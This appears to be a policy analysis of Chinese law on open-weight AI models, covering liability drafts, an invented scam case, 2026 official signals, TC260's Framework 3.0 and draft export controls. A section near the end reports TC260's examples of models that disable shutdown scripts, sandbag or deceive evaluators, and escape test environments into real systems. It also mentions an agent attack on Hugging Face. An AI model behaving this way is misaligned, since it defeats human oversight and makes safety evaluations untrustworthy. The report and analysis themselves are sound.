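A company that hosts a model can fix it after a complaint. Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, bases a legal duty on this ability in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (2025), an article on copyright. He argues that if a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing material, the measures the law requires of the platform can include changing the model's parameters. A developer that has released its weights can fix its own copy, but not the copies other people have downloaded.

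Before release, though, the developer controls everything about the model. In *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024), Zhou Hui argues that companies offering foundation models are central to safety because they can find risks and adjust their own models. But he doubts that they will do this well unprompted, since they favour their own interests and lack computing power for testing.

A common argument for leniency is that open developers cannot predict what others will do with their models. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) describes this unpredictability as a legal risk that regulation needs to contain. The argument is reasonable for freak accidents but weak for removed safeguards. Although no developer can foresee a particular fraud, every developer of a popular open model can foresee that somebody will remove its refusals.

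People who alter or use a model also have control over it. Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong, in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* (2025), count adjusting parameters as one way users control generative AI. They would ask most users only to label AI content and check the results. Professional users doing high-risk work would also have to manage those risks, check the input data and maintain the system. Leyi Zhang goes further in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, arguing that the law should stop treating fine-tuning as ordinary use because it restructures a model's behaviour and risks.

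Commercial gain is a harder criterion to apply, because a laboratory that gives its weights away can still profit from the release. Zhou's first version therefore put little emphasis on price and counted anyone who offers AI to the public as a provider, whether or not they do it for profit.

### Exemption for open models

*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft by Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues (2024), gives open-source models the broadest protection. Article 90 makes those who develop, provide or use an AI derived from a foundation model liable for the illegal harm it causes. If the foundation model's provider knew or should have known of the illegal activity and failed to take the necessary measures, it is jointly and severally liable with them, so a victim can claim the whole sum from any one of the parties. The article exempts open-source models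 from this shared liability.

The exemption makes some sense because a developer that has only posted weights cannot block prompts or close accounts, which Article 87 gives as examples of necessary measures for an AI service. Incentives also matter, because Article 19 commits the state to promoting an open-source ecosystem and letting agreements allocate responsibility within it.

But the exemption protects the developer even when it knows about the fraud and could act, for example by warning the public or asking a hosting site to remove the derivative.

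Article 95 is broader still, because it exempts "free and open-source AI" from the whole law. Article 77 would require developers of general-purpose AI to assess its safety regularly and report the results to regulators, but a company could apparently avoid this by making its model free and open-source. Article 95 also seems to exempt someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result for free, even though Article 90 makes that developer liable. Neither article would protect anyone from claims under China's general tort law, so a victim could still try to prove negligence.

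The drafters also left "open source" undefined, which matters because many companies attach their own restrictions to released weights. *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026), a Chinese journal article on the move from open code to open weights, criticises such licence terms for departing from the open-source tradition while still using its name.

### Exemption with conditions

The first version of the model law by Zhou's team had no exemption. DigiChina translated it into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Under Article 66, a developer or provider that has failed in its duties must pay for the damage unless it can prove that it was not at fault. This helps victims, who have not seen the company's test records. Article 43 requires developers of foundation models, among other duties, to stop serving customers who seriously break the law, which makes sense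 only for hosted models.

Version 2.0 of China's expert draft AI law, from April 2024, added an open-source exemption, which the drafters explained in the University of Cologne's *Q&A with the creators of China's expert draft AI law* (2024). Under Article 71, the supplier of a code module does not have to pay for damage the module causes if the supplier has clearly disclosed what it does and its security risks. The provider of a complete AI system can have its liability reduced or removed only if it proves that it has a strict enough governance system and has carried out the relevant safety measures. The drafters argued that the exemption would encourage open source, which benefits the technology's development, and they paired it with tax relief and government purchasing.

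Their explanation leaves unclear how Article 71 would apply to model weights. A programmer can check the description of a code module by reading the code, but nobody can read a trillion weights to see whether a list of risks is complete. If a court treated weights as a module, a developer could escape liability by publishing warnings that nobody could verify. If it treated them as a whole AI, the developer would have to prove that it had taken precautions. A Chinese laboratory that only publishes weights would then have a legal reason to test them before release. Under Article 59, the national AI regulator would write compliance guidelines for open-source developers, which could specify the tests.

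In June 2025, Zhou, Cao and colleagues released *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, which kept incentives for open source and introduced a "safe harbor" for generative AI that limits companies' liability when it is hard to tell who caused the harm.

One of its authors, Zhu Yue of Tongji University, defends openness on wider grounds in *China's emerging regulation toward an open future for AI*, which he published with colleagues in *Science* in October 2025. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), they praise China for letting developers post models on GitHub or Hugging Face without filing. They argue that governments can enforce standards against reckless development and misuse only if countries cooperate closely, and that such cooperation requires openness. That argument supports sharing in general more than it supports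 publishing any particular model. The filing exemption also doesn't protect developers from lawsuits, so it leaves open whether they owe compensation.

### A scam run on a derivative model

The differences are easier to see in an invented case. A Shenzhen lab tests a language model, publishes its weights for free and warns that people could use it for scams. An anonymous programmer removes the refusals, fine-tunes the model on transcripts of calls by bank staff and uploads the new version, also for free. A gang uses it to persuade a retired teacher to transfer 300,000 yuan, then disappears.

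Every approach makes the gang liable. The table compares the other two parties.

| Approach | The laboratory | The programmer |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption (Model Law 1.0, in DigiChina's translation) | Pays if it failed in its duties and cannot prove it was not at fault | Same rule, with a much weaker defence |
| Exemption (Zhang Linghan and colleagues) | Does not share liability, even if it knew of the fraud | Liable under Article 90, but perhaps outside the law under Article 95 |
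| Conditional exemption (Model Law 2.0) | Pays less or nothing if it proves strict governance and safety measures | Liable, since removing refusals is hard to present as a safety measure |
| Liability according to control (Leyi Zhang) | Probably answers only for what it controlled before the change | Probably bears most of the responsibility |
| Exemption below a capability threshold | Exempt if the model falls below the threshold | Liable |

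This laboratory tested its model and gave a warning, so it would probably pay nothing under most of these rules. A laboratory that published without tests or warnings and then ignored reports of the derivative for three months could be liable under either version of the model law, but it would still not be liable under Article 90 of Zhang Linghan's draft.

Even then the teacher might lose. She would have to show that the laboratory's carelessness caused her loss, and the laboratory could reply that many other models write convincing scripts and that fraudsters also write them without AI. Its warning did not protect her either, since only the programmer and perhaps the gang read it. Warnings about inherited flaws are more useful, because a company like the Guangzhou chatbot firm could act on them.

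### Withdrawing protection from the most capable models

A law could exempt most open developers but not those whose models exceed a certain level of capability. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolue, both of Tongji University, leave room for such a rule but do not propose that China adopt it now. They want policy on open models to rely mainly on incentives, with a system that gives early warning of risks. They also recommend designing a categorised regulatory framework in advance, in case policy shifts towards control.

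The drafts have stricter tiers, but these depend mainly on how important an AI is and how much harm it could do. Zhou's first version would require a permit to develop or provide products on a "negative list" drawn up by the national regulator. Zhang Linghan and colleagues would presume that the provider of "critical AI" is at fault unless it proves otherwise. But Article 95 excludes free and open-source AI from the whole law, so a powerful open model would not fall under that tier. A capability threshold would instead end the exemption for the models that could do the most damage.

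There are good reasons to place stricter duties on developers of very capable models. Harm from such models is easier to foresee and may be too large for any defendant to repair, and the few companies that can train them can also afford to test them. *颠覆性技术开源模式的伦理治理挑战* (2025), an article on the ethics of open release in AI and synthetic biology, likewise recommends risk tiers that change over time.

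A separate question is what a developer should owe once its model is above the threshold. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu argues that labelling an activity high-risk is not enough to justify strict liability, which makes someone pay without being at fault. On this view, a laboratory with a very capable model should take more care but should not have to pay for every crime committed with a copy. The threshold would also be irrelevant to the retired teacher, because a scam needs fluent language and patience, and a model can supply both while scoring far below any line drawn for weapons or hacking.

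### Redress for victims and the fear of ending release

Exempting open source from liability would leave the teacher able to sue only the gang, which she cannot find, and a programmer whose name she doesn't know. Choi rejects the reasoning behind such an exemption in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*. He compares special treatment for open source to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits, and argues that giving something away does not entitle the giver to cause harm with impunity.

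Zhang Linghan and colleagues propose other ways for victims to seek redress, but none suits this case. Article 91 lets an injured person claim from an insurer if the AI's provider or user has a policy, but a gang will not have bought one. Prosecutors and consumer organisations could sue on behalf of many victims under Article 92, but they too would need a defendant. The hosting site may be a better target. Xiong explains that Chinese courts usually extend the rules for online storage services to newer kinds of platform, and a site that stores other people's models closely resembles a storage service. If the site ignored a complaint about the derivative, it might have to compensate later victims, though probably not the teacher.

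Supporters of exemption fear that liability would end open release. Liao and Zhang cite the European Union, where they think strict regulation made companies miss their best chance to catch up and then fall further behind. Regulation is only one possible cause, since European companies also have less capital and computing power than American ones. Liability is more likely to end open release by a university or a start-up than by Alibaba. A small developer cannot estimate the damage that strangers might do with its model, and one lawsuit could cost more than the model ever earned.

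A conditional exemption addresses much of this, because the developer has to pay only for failures it could have prevented before release. The developer must still pay for testing and record-keeping, so a start-up releasing a small model might need lighter requirements than Alibaba releasing a large one.

Lawmakers could instead put most of the burden on the people who alter models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, points out that these people can undo the original developer's safety work and so make rules on that developer ineffective. But it also notes that they are numerous and diverse. Some, like the programmer in the scam, publish under names that can't be traced to them.

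## Summer 2026: official talk of limits, and the third framework

While legal scholars debated who should pay for harm done with a released model, officials were discussing whether foreigners should have access to the most advanced models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met with AI companies about possible limits on that access. By mid-September Xi Jinping had given a speech that both supporters and critics of open release could quote, a state-media account had proposed limits based on capability, and TC260 had published the third edition of its framework. Chinese companies kept publishing weights during this period.

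### The ministry's meetings with companies

Fanny Potkin of Reuters based her story on three unnamed people who knew about the discussions, which involved companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of the sources said participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. Two also said the scope was still undecided and the limits might apply only to future models. Reuters could not establish whether or when the limits would take effect. Webster quotes the story's main passages and comments on them in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

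The meetings concerned foreign access, which is much easier to restrict for a closed model. Alibaba and ByteDance, whose top products were closed at the time, could refuse foreign accounts. Z.ai could not do that for GLM-5.2, by some measures the world's best open model, because anyone in China with a copy of the weights could send it abroad. Webster therefore considers two measures a company could take before release, training the model to do less or keeping the strongest version private. Removing a model that is already online would achieve little beyond formal compliance.

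MOFCOM, the export regulator, led the meetings rather than the CAC, which matters because safety and trade concerns would lead to different limits. Webster writes that officials could decide that open releases are too risky or that they weaken China's competitiveness. A safety rule would hold back a model that could help someone build a weapon, even if foreign competitors had nothing to learn from it, while a trade rule might hold back a harmless model because its design was valuable.

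Webster suggested that signs of government action would include laboratories closing their best models after previously publishing them, or open models coming out with limits that officials had required. He had reason to be careful about the first sign. When Alibaba kept its top model private for the first time that spring, he and others wondered whether other companies would follow. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai then released theirs openly, and Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8.

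Z.ai came closest to the other sign. In August it said it would delay the weights of GLM-5.3 by up to two weeks to strengthen protections against offensive use, according to Inc. Russia. The company cited its own safety concerns and did not mention any government requirement. A company that had agreed to a limit in a private meeting might give the same explanation, so it would be hard for an outsider to tell the difference.

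### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for coding web interfaces, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China. Xi urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", and some observers concluded that China had settled on open release.

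Webster thinks they read too much into one line. Xi offered "four views" on international AI development. He began with openness and shared benefit, but followed this with a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended the speech by asking for better measures against loss of control.

Xi's phrase "open source and openness" is also older than the models it now describes. Webster traces it to China's 2017 plan for AI development, whose drafters were thinking of sharing software and technical advances across many industries. The phrase now covers open weights too, but a company could keep one dangerous model private without contradicting a general policy of openness.

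"Loss of control" is just as broad. Webster cites Matt Sheehan's point that "control" in Chinese official language means more than keeping an AI system from going rogue. It could equally refer to state control of information or keeping a powerful tool away from criminals. Xi's closing remark is therefore weak evidence that he was thinking of downloadable models. An official who wanted limits could still cite it, just as Alibaba could cite his praise of open source.

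### A state-media proposal to limit release by capability

On 27 July the CCTV News account on Tencent's news site carried Yuyuan Tantian's article on open models, which was mainly a reply to American critics. It quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called the path of open models "very dangerous", and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had compared releasing large models to selling nuclear weapons in shops. It also mentioned reports that Washington was considering a ban on Chinese open models, and a letter in which nearly 200 founders of American start-ups opposed a ban.

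Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 was a good counterexample for the writers, because the attack had come from closed models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, processed more than 10,000 attack logs within hours. CBS News separately reported Hugging Face's trouble with closed models, so that account does not depend on Chinese state media.

The writers then conceded more than the argument required. China supports openness, Yuyuan Tantian wrote, but this does not mean that it wants every capability to spread without conditions. The article proposed deciding which abilities developers may publish, which they should share only in part, and which need access controls. People who work on AI policy had told the account how this might look:

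- Developers could publish basic abilities.
- They could open some frontier abilities to a limited extent.
- Companies could keep commercial services closed.
- High-risk abilities would need access controls and safety tests.

Developers would test for dangerous abilities before release. After release, somebody would have to handle vulnerability reports, notify others of serious incidents and deal with derivative versions. The writers asked who that should be but did not answer.

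This is close to what Xiao Qian proposed in March, and it has the same difficulty. People download the whole model, so in practice the developer would have to train out the risky abilities, if it could, or withhold the whole model.

The state broadcaster runs the account that published the article, so officials probably found the ideas acceptable, but the proposals came from unnamed specialists and committed no ministry to anything. The writers described the real choice as one between indiscriminate blocking and graded governance. They also had a diplomatic reason to propose graded rules, because rules based on capability would be harder to use against Chinese models than rules based on nationality.

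The main signals up to September rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Basis | What it implies for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, before the Shanghai conference | MOFCOM's meetings with companies | Three unnamed people, through Reuters | Limits discussed; scope and timing undecided |
| 17 July | Xi's speech | Public remarks by the head of state | Support for open source, with a call to guard against loss of control |
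| 27 July | Yuyuan Tantian's article | State-media account, citing unnamed specialists | Release according to capability |
| 14 September | Framework 3.0 | Official text of TC260; not binding | Names weaknesses of open models |

The only signal of possible restrictions from inside a ministry has the weakest sourcing, and the official texts stop well short of it.

### What TC260 now writes about open models

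TC260 published Framework 3.0 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. The South Korean site OhmyNews reports that 26 research bodies, universities and companies were involved. In the preface, TC260 adopts Xi's phrase about risk awareness and controllability as a guiding principle but does not repeat his support for open source.

In clause 2.1.1(b), TC260 warns that users can remove open models' safeguards and that developers cannot make "global updates and repairs" (全局更新修复). It attributes unreliable safety mechanisms in general to insufficient alignment, the part of training that teaches a model to follow safety rules. It also criticizes closed models because their rules are secret, users cannot adjust those rules, and the models may misjudge a situation. Hugging Face's staff encountered such a misjudgment, although TC260 does not mention the case in the clause.

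The 2025 edition warned of inherited defects and malicious models, and the new clause also explains what makes them hard to prevent. TC260 is more cautious than some Western experts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless".

TC260 does not conclude in the clause that developers should deal with dangerous abilities before release. It lists the faults of open and closed models side by side, which avoids suggesting that closed ones are safer. A company could read the clause as a reason to test harder, or to prefer open models because outsiders can inspect them.

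TC260 also warns in clause 2.1.1(c) that attackers may alter a model's weights or plant backdoors, which is a risk for companies that download models from unfamiliar uploaders. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC technical centre that helped write the framework, told CCTV News that China still lacked regular professional testing for backdoors in open-source components, for contaminated training data and for the strength of safety guardrails. The national standard that took effect in November 2025 already asks providers to check for backdoors. Wang's remark suggests that ten months later many were not doing this well, or that nobody was checking their work.

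### Cyberattacks, supply chains and components

The third edition has a new emphasis on hacking. In clause 2.2.3(a), TC260 writes that AI greatly reduces the skill needed for a cyberattack, letting people carry out complex ones by giving instructions in ordinary language. It says attackers might even build and spread autonomous cyberweapons. In the next clause, it adds that defences based on fixed rules and known samples may fail, and that uneven AI development could upset the balance between countries' defensive abilities.

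In clause 2.2.3, TC260 attributes all this to AI in general and does not connect it to open weights. Open weights are one of the main ways hacking ability could spread. They could also reduce the unevenness that TC260 worries about, by giving defenders in poorer countries tools they could not otherwise afford.

The passages on supply chains concern shortages and faulty parts. As in 2024, TC260 accuses certain countries of using export controls to cut off AI supplies, and its list of what China could lose now covers chips, software, tools and services. Open models are a safeguard against such cut-offs, and they would also protect other countries that depend on Chinese models from a cut-off by Beijing.

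Clause 2.1.4(b) warns of flaws and backdoors in components, including development frameworks, software libraries, communication protocols, and the plug-ins and skills that agents use. The list omits models, as did TC260's 2024 advice on suppliers, though the clause on altered weights partly makes up for this.

### Models that deceive testers or refuse to stop

In earlier editions of its framework, TC260 treated AI escaping human control mostly as a future possibility. The 2026 text treats part of this risk as current. Clause 2.1.1(d) describes models that break rules to complete a task, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities and refuse users' instructions.

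A box beside the clause gives examples, which TC260 takes from reports in the industry without naming any company:

- Some models kept working after an instruction to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were under evaluation, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done to get a better result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

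The last example closely matches the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the July attack on Hugging Face. The shutdown example resembles what Fangcun AI and Concordia AI later reported about DeepSeek's models that autumn.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety evaluations less valid. This supports Xiao Qian's case for restricting the release of deceptive models, although TC260 does not mention open weights in the clause.

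TC260 also proposes shared guidelines for "catastrophic risks" from AI, but for now only as a subject for research. Such guidelines might include a rule about which weights a company should never publish. In the preface, TC260 asks whether models that improve themselves could develop faster than people can foresee or control.

### Five grades, and what they measure

In section 1.2, TC260 keeps the three grading factors of the 2025 edition: application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of application. OhmyNews describes the result as a five-level scale with more detailed rules for each industry. CCTV News says the new edition puts more weight than its predecessors on grading and on measures that organisations can carry out.

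As in 2025, a laboratory that wants to publish a model cannot know how strangers will use the weights. Yuyuan Tantian's proposal avoids this problem by starting from what the model can do. To limit releases, officials would have to give the level of intelligence much more weight than the other factors, or write a separate scale for models.

### Which parts could become binding

Wen Yuheng, the AI law scholar, told CCTV News that companies have a commercial reason to follow the voluntary framework because users will trust them more. This incentive is probably stronger for a company selling a chatbot to Chinese hospitals than for a laboratory whose weights attract developers because they are powerful and free. The day after the framework's release, journalists asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about American researchers' warnings, and he cited the framework as evidence that China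 takes AI risks seriously (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

Li Yangchun, an official at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, gave the clearest idea of how enforcement might work. CCTV News quoted Li describing a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party verification, and reviews and spot checks by regulators. These checks would amount to a release review if they were applied before a developer uploaded its weights. The CCTV report does not say when they should take place, only that companies should build safety into every step from design to a product's "exit".

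China is much closer to binding rules for agents than for open models. The framework's appendix on managing agents' risks takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text, while the guidelines on developing models and algorithms take up two. OhmyNews compares the appendix to personnel management because, under it, organisations give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, require a person to approve risky actions, and cancel the agent's credentials when they retire it.

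China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Concordia AI's Brian Tse called the world's first, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. The joint policy on agents from May already asks developers to be able to detect, interrupt and reverse an agent's improper behaviour. If the standard follows the same approach, it will apply to a company that builds an agent on a downloaded model. The laboratory that published the model might have no duties under it, since weights cannot act until someone connects them to tools.

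Industry groups may write rules for open models before the state does. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told CCTV News that trade bodies could collect examples of good practice and bring users and security firms together to write group standards, some of which might later become industry or national standards. Tests for backdoors in open-source components would be a natural subject, since Wang Zhiwei had said such tests were lacking and they would help companies that install open models.

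### Why Beijing had not restricted release

In August, Webster drew on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts to offer four hypotheses for why the government had let companies keep publishing weights. The summer's events support some of these hypotheses better than others.

Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will act against open models once they help dissidents to organise, because anyone who wants to reach many people in China must use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. The models also have some political discipline trained into them, and the best ones need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is far too large for a personal computer.

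United Daily News, citing a *New York Times* report, says Beijing fears that open models could evade its censorship and that attackers could feed chatbots manipulated data to make them give subversive answers. But the government already has rules for chatbots that serve the Chinese public, and it would gain little by stopping foreigners from downloading the weights. The record fits Webster's view, though an embarrassing case inside China could change that.

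Webster thinks it entirely possible that models' hacking ability will eventually lead officials to restrict their release. He expects officials to act when security risks that they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He adds that China would face blame from abroad if a Chinese model caused a disaster, and compares this to the recriminations over Covid.

Officials became more worried during the summer. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Both American models are closed, so keeping Chinese weights private would not protect China from them and might deprive Chinese defenders of good tools.

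This reasoning will weaken as Chinese models catch up. Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and confirming vulnerabilities, though it trailed at writing exploits. Z.ai later released the weights, after security partners had tested the model. If its claim is right, it made public part of the ability that Chen's ministry feared in American hands. Officials may have accepted the company's precautions, or they may care much more about exploits than about finding flaws. Sheehan, quoted by United Daily News, expects that officials would never allow the unrestricted release of a truly dangerous model.

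**Biological and chemical weapons.** Webster suggests that a demonstration of an AI-designed pathogen, ideally in a laboratory, could alarm leaders enough to bring new controls, though they might still choose cleaner training data or better refusals over a ban on open release. This explanation is the hardest to test because it depends on such a demonstration taking place. TC260's advice to keep weapons data out of training supports Webster's point that officials could try other remedies first. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 findings on biology and chemistry led to no public restriction, so a benchmark result alone is probably not enough to bring new controls.

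Chinese experts told Webster that American companies, being ahead, would probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, giving Beijing time to block a release or require specific protections. The attack on Hugging Face by an American company's agents was almost a test case. Within two months, TC260 had described the behaviour in its framework and a senior regulator had warned about it.

The public response did not include a limit on weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 within weeks of the attack, and Yuyuan Tantian used the episode to defend open models. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Webster cites, thinks a major incident could lead Beijing to stop the most advanced open releases without closing all of them. If so, this incident was not serious enough or involved the wrong kind of model. Officials would also have less than the full lag of several months to act, because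 they would have to notice a danger, agree on a response and tell companies before the next release. Where a Chinese model leads, as K3 briefly did in web coding, there may be no American warning.

Webster is uneasy about asking why Beijing has not restricted open models. He writes that observers who ask this assume restrictions should have been expected, much as American political scientists spent years asking why China had not become a democracy. If Reuters' sources were right, the July report gives the question a firmer basis, because it suggests that officials were considering limits. But all four explanations are mainly about harm that a model might do to China or its government. The ministry that reportedly led the discussions oversees China's technology exports, and in October it proposed controls to keep valuable technology at home.

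## October 2026: draft export controls and what they would mean for open weights

On 16 October 2026, three months after the reported talks about foreign access, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue. AI accounts for 23, solar power for 12 and biomedicine for five. The draft would make the weights of the largest and highest-ranked Chinese models a controlled export, but companies could still publish them under a simplified procedure.

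MOFCOM's draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26, which would need an export licence. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. In recent years MOFCOM had mostly used the catalogue for rare earths, magnets and battery materials, though it added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok.

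In a question-and-answer note that ITHome reproduced, MOFCOM describes the revision as routine and says it consulted major companies beforehand, which fits Reuters' account of the July meetings. The public had until 15 November to comment, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still treats the measures as a proposal, but it also describes the comment period as open, so the law firm may have written it some weeks earlier.

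### Three tests for a covered model

One of the restricted entries covers the "core technology" of large models. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train it.
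- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for some ability or measure when the company exports it.

The first test has no effect for now. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, found that no released Chinese model had reached the threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, use the same threshold.

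The second test would catch more models. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Chinese laboratories are short of chips, and many use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text. If its name follows Alibaba's usual convention, the last model has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses about 95 billion at a time, or 4%. A model like this needs much less computing power to train than its size suggests, so the first test would miss it.

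A developer could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but the industry is moving toward larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). MOFCOM promises to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but unless it raises the threshold, most Chinese flagship models may soon exceed it.

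The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. MOFCOM and its partner ministry would rely on public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industry platforms, none of which they name. The rankings may measure overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else, so a model could need a licence because it ranked in the top ten for safety.

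Which models rank in the top ten depends heavily on the choice of list. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports the rankings for the week after 12 October from Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes in blind comparisons. Kimi K3 came tenth for coding but sixteenth overall. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has fewer than 2 trillion parameters, came eleventh for coding, one point behind Kimi K3 and well within the margin of error. Arena listed two versions each of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 separately, and a regulator who merged them would put MiMo in the top ten.

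Positions also change quickly. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fell from tenth to twentieth in five weeks on Arena's list for web interfaces. In the later results, from ITHome in November, no Chinese model was in the overall top 20, but Alibaba's new Qwen4 Max was ninth for web interfaces.

A general model could also fall under entries unrelated to the three tests. The restricted list includes translation technology for Chinese and for ethnic minority languages, and technology that lets agents plan tasks, work together and use tools. These entries apply only above set performance levels. Developers of the leading open models advertise them for this kind of agent work.

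### Models trained on "important data"

Press accounts disagree about whether training on "important data" would be a separate ground for restriction. The Straits Times reported that the draft would restrict models that were trained on such data and also had 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten place. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the training data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds.

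Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the draft's annex, treats important data as a separate entry with its own exclusions. The firm warns that a model that qualifies for those exclusions may still be covered as core technology. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an English summary by the American law firm Akin, also lists the two separately.

China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. This entry does not cover a model trained on important data that was lawfully available to the public. It also does not cover a model if the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, did not substantially improve core research ability in its field, and cannot reappear in the model's output, provided the developer took the necessary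 precautions. A separate entry prohibits the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category.

Under the draft's text, a model with 3 trillion parameters needs a licence even if its developer trained it only on public web pages. A tiny model may also need one if its developer trained it on sensitive records, because the requirement can apply even when the training data stays in China. The Straits Times' reading would instead allow a laboratory to publish a model of any size without a licence if it kept important data out of the training.

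Dozens of Chinese local governments have built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems, and some may have fine-tuned them on internal records. The original weights are public, but under the draft controls, an agency that posted its own version on Hugging Face might be exporting a controlled model.

### Malware and the search for flaws

Two entries concern hacking. MOFCOM would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates malicious code, adapts it to get around defences and produces variants that security software does not recognise. The ban would apply only to technology that exceeds certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Technology that uses AI to find vulnerabilities would need an export licence if it met specified benchmarks. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say the treatment is milder because defenders also use such technology.

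The entries are easiest to apply to specialised tools. ARTEX, the program Vapor Panda used, would be a plausible candidate for control, but public copies already exist. Akin notes that the exclusion for public technology covers every AI entry, including the prohibited ones, so the malware entry would not apply to a publicly available tool.

It is less clear whether the malware entry could cover a general model that writes good attack software. MOFCOM's note refers to technology that "can be used" (可被用于) to attack sensitive systems, which is broad enough to include such a model. But the prohibition on high-performance agents covers those designed specifically or mainly for sensitive settings, according to World Journal's *反制美封鎖晶片 中收緊AI大模型出口* (2026), and a general model would rarely meet that description.

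If officials did apply the malware entry to a general model's weights, the developer could not lawfully publish them, because simplified licensing is available only for restricted technologies. Developers would have a strong reason to reduce a model's hacking ability before release. Nothing in MOFCOM's note suggests that the ministry plans to use the entry this way, but it is the part of the draft that could most directly block a general model's release because of its capabilities.

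The consequences would be milder for vulnerability discovery. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 at this task. If a similar model met MOFCOM's benchmarks, its developer would need a licence but could use the simplified procedure to publish the weights.

### Publishing, selling and renting a model

MOFCOM's main test is whether a restricted technology moves from China to another country. The controls therefore do not cover services that foreign customers use through an API, an app or a website. They also do not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, though MOFCOM has not defined "lightweight".

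Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export and needs a licence. A Chinese company that puts the model on its own overseas cloud can use "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", because MOFCOM considers the risk fairly controllable. A company that sells the weights to a foreign bank for use on the bank's machines is not promised these measures.

The draft controls do not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A new open release of a restricted model counts as an export but qualifies for automatic licensing, which MOFCOM says will "basically" allow companies to export as soon as they file (基本实现"即报即出"). Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes this in English as exports that proceed upon registration.

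A company could therefore find it easier to give a model to the whole world than to sell it to one foreign customer. That fits MOFCOM's stated aim of supporting open source, but makes much less sense if the aim is to know who has the model. A company facing a slow licence for a commercial sale could publish the weights and sell help with installation instead.

The announcement offers automatic licensing only for biomedicine, according to ITHome's summary. HK01, a Hong Kong news site, wrongly suggests that any licensing deal that leaves ownership in China can use it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that companies cannot rely on any of the facilitation measures until the final catalogue and its procedures are in force.

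### Registration since October

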